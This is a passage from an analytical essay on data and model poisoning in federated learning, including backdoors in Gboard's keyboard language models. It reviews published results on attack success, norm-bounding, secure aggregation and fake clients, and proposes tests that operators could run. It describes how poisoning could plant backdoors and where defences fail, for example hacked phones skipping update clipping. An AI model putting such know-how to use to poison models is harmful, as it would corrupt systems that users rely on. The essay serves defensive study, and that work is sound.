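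However, Google trains Gboard's language models separately by language and location, so a billion is the wrong total for any single model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that between 0.8 and 16.6 million devices are available for each training task. In the smallest of these populations, 1% is only 8,000 phones, and 0.01% is 80, which would cost about $2,000, not counting the work of breaking into them. The limits may therefore be too low for a model that serves a small language.

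### Losses under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations with 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round and averaged their updates without any defence.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients poison the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
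| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic levels of attack. The results for data poisoning support this, especially since each malicious FEMNIST client had 20,000 mislabelled examples, compared with about 20 at an honest client. They suggest capping the number of examples each client may use, which is a simple defence against data poisoning because the attacker does not control the software that enforces the cap.

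The model poisoning results are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the 34,000 clients is about three, and a system that loses ten points of accuracy to three clients is not highly robust. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that a competitor could benefit from a loss of only three to seven points, which the operator might never notice without knowing how accurate the model could have been.

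The figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's detailed results, the FEMNIST loss is about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks. In addition, 0.01% of the stated number of clients would be a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10 and half a client on Purchase, so those entries cannot describe a whole number of attackers.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, not its final accuracy, which makes plain averaging look safer than it is. They observe that learning under plain averaging stops as soon as the server selects one model poisoner, which can send an update of any length. The last column therefore probably shows the model's accuracy before that happened.

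With three attackers among 34,000 clients and 50 clients per round, the server would select an attacker in about two of the 500 rounds. In roughly one run in nine, it would never select one. An operator who tests the model after every round could return to an earlier copy and keep most of the accuracy, but one who releases the final model without testing it could release a useless model.

### Sampling in larger rounds

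Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the low losses to client sampling, since most rounds include no attacker when the server selects only a few clients. This protection weakens as rounds get larger. If the server selects $n$ clients and attackers control a share $f$ of the population, each round includes an average of $nf$ clients controlled by attackers. Gboard's rounds need updates from at least 6,500 phones. The table compares the FEMNIST simulation with hypothetical attacks on Gboard and on a federation of ten hospitals.

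| Federation | Clients per round | Attackers' share | Attackers per round, on average | Rounds with an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST simulation | 50 | 3 of 34,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Gboard | 6,500 | 0.01% | 0.65 | 48% |
| Ten hospitals | 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 100% |

If Gboard used plain averaging with no limit on updates, attackers who controlled 0.01% of the phones could ruin a model within the first few rounds. In the experiments, selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging but had no noticeable effect under the robust rules.

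### Limits on update length

Norm-bounding, the clipping rule described earlier, removes most of this danger. If each client's update is clipped to a maximum length of $C$, attackers who make up a share $f$ of the clients in a round can contribute at most $fC$ to the average, or $0.0001C$ if they are 0.01% of those clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared norm-bounding with two more elaborate rules, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. At the attack levels they consider realistic, accuracy fell by no more than about one point under any of the three. When 10% of FEMNIST clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding did. The more elaborate rules did better only in a much longer test, where 0.1% of clients poisoned the model over 5,000 rounds. Norm-bounding lost up to five points in that test, and the other two lost nothing. This exception matters because Gboard's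 models typically train for several thousand rounds.

Gboard already limits update length, but for privacy reasons. Its training shortens long updates and adds random noise to their sum to provide differential privacy, which guarantees that the trained model would be almost the same without any one user's data. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) states that all new federated training of Gboard's production language models must use differential privacy. Shejwalkar and colleagues had described plain averaging as the only rule in practical use, so at least one major deployment is now better protected than the plain-averaging systems they defended.

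In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, however, the phone shortens its own update, so a hacked phone could skip this step. The server could apply the limit again, but not if it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets it see only the sum of the updates. Xu and colleagues used this protocol for two of their models. A timer that stops phones from taking part again too soon also runs on the phone, so a hacked phone could ignore it too.

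### Defences on existing platforms

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the defences offered by 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning.

| Robust aggregation | Platforms |
| --- | --- |
| None listed | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedScale, FedML, FedLab, PFLlib |
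| Krum | IBM Federated Learning |
| Krum and Bulyan | FederatedScope (Alibaba), Flower |

The table probably overstates how exposed these platforms are. Twelve of the 14 support differential privacy, which often includes a limit on update length. Operators can also add their own rules.

The rules that platforms do offer are poor choices when clients have different data. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, plain averaging and norm-bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Switching on Krum could therefore lower accuracy by about 40 points, far more than any attack in the earlier table did.

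### Backdoors under random selection

The sceptical results cover only attacks on overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled data can insert a backdoor even when the server uses recent defences, although the same kind of poisoning hardly affects overall accuracy.

Chen and colleagues point out that many papers on backdoor attacks assume a fixed number of attackers in every round, although real servers select clients at random. Suppose that a server selects 10 of 100 clients per round and an attack needs at least four malicious clients among them. To have a 99% chance of this in a given round, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients if the server can draw the same client twice, or 69 if it cannot. In the second case, with only ten malicious clients, four or more would take part in fewer than 1% of rounds.

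This calculation rules out attacks that need several malicious clients in every round, but a weaker attack spread over more rounds needs far fewer. With ten malicious clients out of 100, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also give the probability of an attack lasting five rounds as 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. With ten malicious clients, the chance that five successive rounds each include at least one is about 13%.

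Chen and colleagues then tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of the 100 clients malicious. The server used FedAvg without a defence, and the tasks covered images, text and tabular data. In the ideal setting, clients had evenly mixed data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. The practical setting had label skew, slower devices and lost connections. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds and measured how much it fluctuated, because success in the final round alone can be a brief peak.

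The paper presents the results as curves without stating the values, but the differences are large enough to describe. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, success depended heavily on the attack and the data:

- On Texas-100, a set of hospital discharge records, the edge-case backdoor stayed effective, while three other attacks were much weaker at every share of malicious clients.
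- On Purchase, the distributed backdoor succeeded often at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would probably notice.
- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a larger share of malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful, and some attacks that succeeded often on average varied widely between rounds. Heterogeneity seems to have made these attacks less reliable, although it helps attackers against robust rules. The experiment varied the data, devices and connections together, so it does not show which of them weakened the attacks.

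The practical setting used by Chen and colleagues also favours attackers by the standards of Shejwalkar and colleagues. The lowest share tested, 1%, is ten times the proposed limit for data poisoning and a hundred times the limit for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues left out their incomplete results for attacks on general accuracy, so the study does not test the main sceptical claim.

### Fake accounts

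An attacker may be able to use fake accounts instead of hacking phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep fake accounts out, and argue that a company with millions of them should improve its account checks before it deploys federated learning. Fake accounts exist on that scale elsewhere, and the paper cites a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them in 2019.

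Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish between real clients that an attacker has taken over and fake clients that the attacker has created. Fake clients are cheaper because free software can simulate many phones on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri are well protected against fake clients, but consider apps built on third-party software more vulnerable. They also see a risk in cameras and routers, since criminals already sell access to large numbers of hacked ones.

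The number of fake clients an attacker needs depends on the number of honest ones. To control 10% of all clients, an attacker would need about 89,000 fakes in a system with 800,000 honest phones, but only about 1,100 in an app with 10,000 honest users. A small company that has just launched an app may therefore face a greater risk than Google, and it probably has weaker account checks.

Later attack papers, including *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), report damage to models protected by robust aggregation while assuming that attackers know less and coordinate less.

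### One member in ten

Low percentages of malicious clients do not apply to small federations. One malicious hospital in a federation of ten is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Even with norm-bounding, it can contribute a tenth of $C$ to each average, a thousand times as much as 0.01% of phones can. In *Federated learning under attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues tested data poisoning by one client in ten, which is an unrealistic share for phones but the smallest possible in a federation of ten.

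Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a federation of 50 organisations and found that data poisoning had a negligible effect. The attackers were a small share of the organisations' customers or patients, and the organisations themselves were honest.

They did not test model poisoning by an organisation because they consider it impractical. An outsider would have to control a bank's or hospital's systems throughout training, and a member that cheated would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. These obstacles are a good reason to expect few deliberate attacks, but contracts do not prevent software faults, which can produce equally harmful updates. Contracts may also do little to deter manipulation too subtle to distinguish from honest differences between members.

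### The public record

There appears to be no publicly documented poisoning attack on a running federation. The abstract of *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) refers to documented incidents in healthcare, finance and other fields, but names none.

The lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent, highly damaging attacks, because users would probably notice if a widely used keyboard started making absurd suggestions. It is much weaker evidence against subtle attacks. An operator may never detect a two-point loss in accuracy, a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and companies have little reason to publicise either. If the server uses secure aggregation, the operator also can't examine individual updates afterwards.

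### What operators could measure

The most useful missing figure is the share of clients that attackers control. Operators could publish how many fake or hacked devices their checks find, and estimate how many they miss by planting test devices. For example, if the checks find 900 of 1,000 planted devices and 90 attackers' devices, attackers probably control about 100 devices in total. This assumes that attackers' devices are as easy to detect as the planted ones, so the true number could be higher.

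Operators could also test attacks on a copy of a production model, which they would never release. Staff would control a known share of the clients, such as 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, while the server kept its usual round size and trained for thousands of rounds. The test should include backdoors and measure both final accuracy and the best accuracy reached during training. It should be run several times with a limit on update length and several times without one.

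If accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal and backdoors failed when 0.1% of phones were compromised, the sceptics would be right to doubt that poisoning seriously threatens large federations of phones. Norm-bounding would not be enough protection if 80 phones could plant a lasting backdoor in the model for a language with few speakers.

A federation of hospitals would need a separate test in which each member takes a turn as the attacker. The test should include at least one honest hospital with unusual patients and measure that hospital's accuracy when there is no attack. If attacks are rare, it is hard to justify a defence that lowers this hospital's accuracy more than an attack would.
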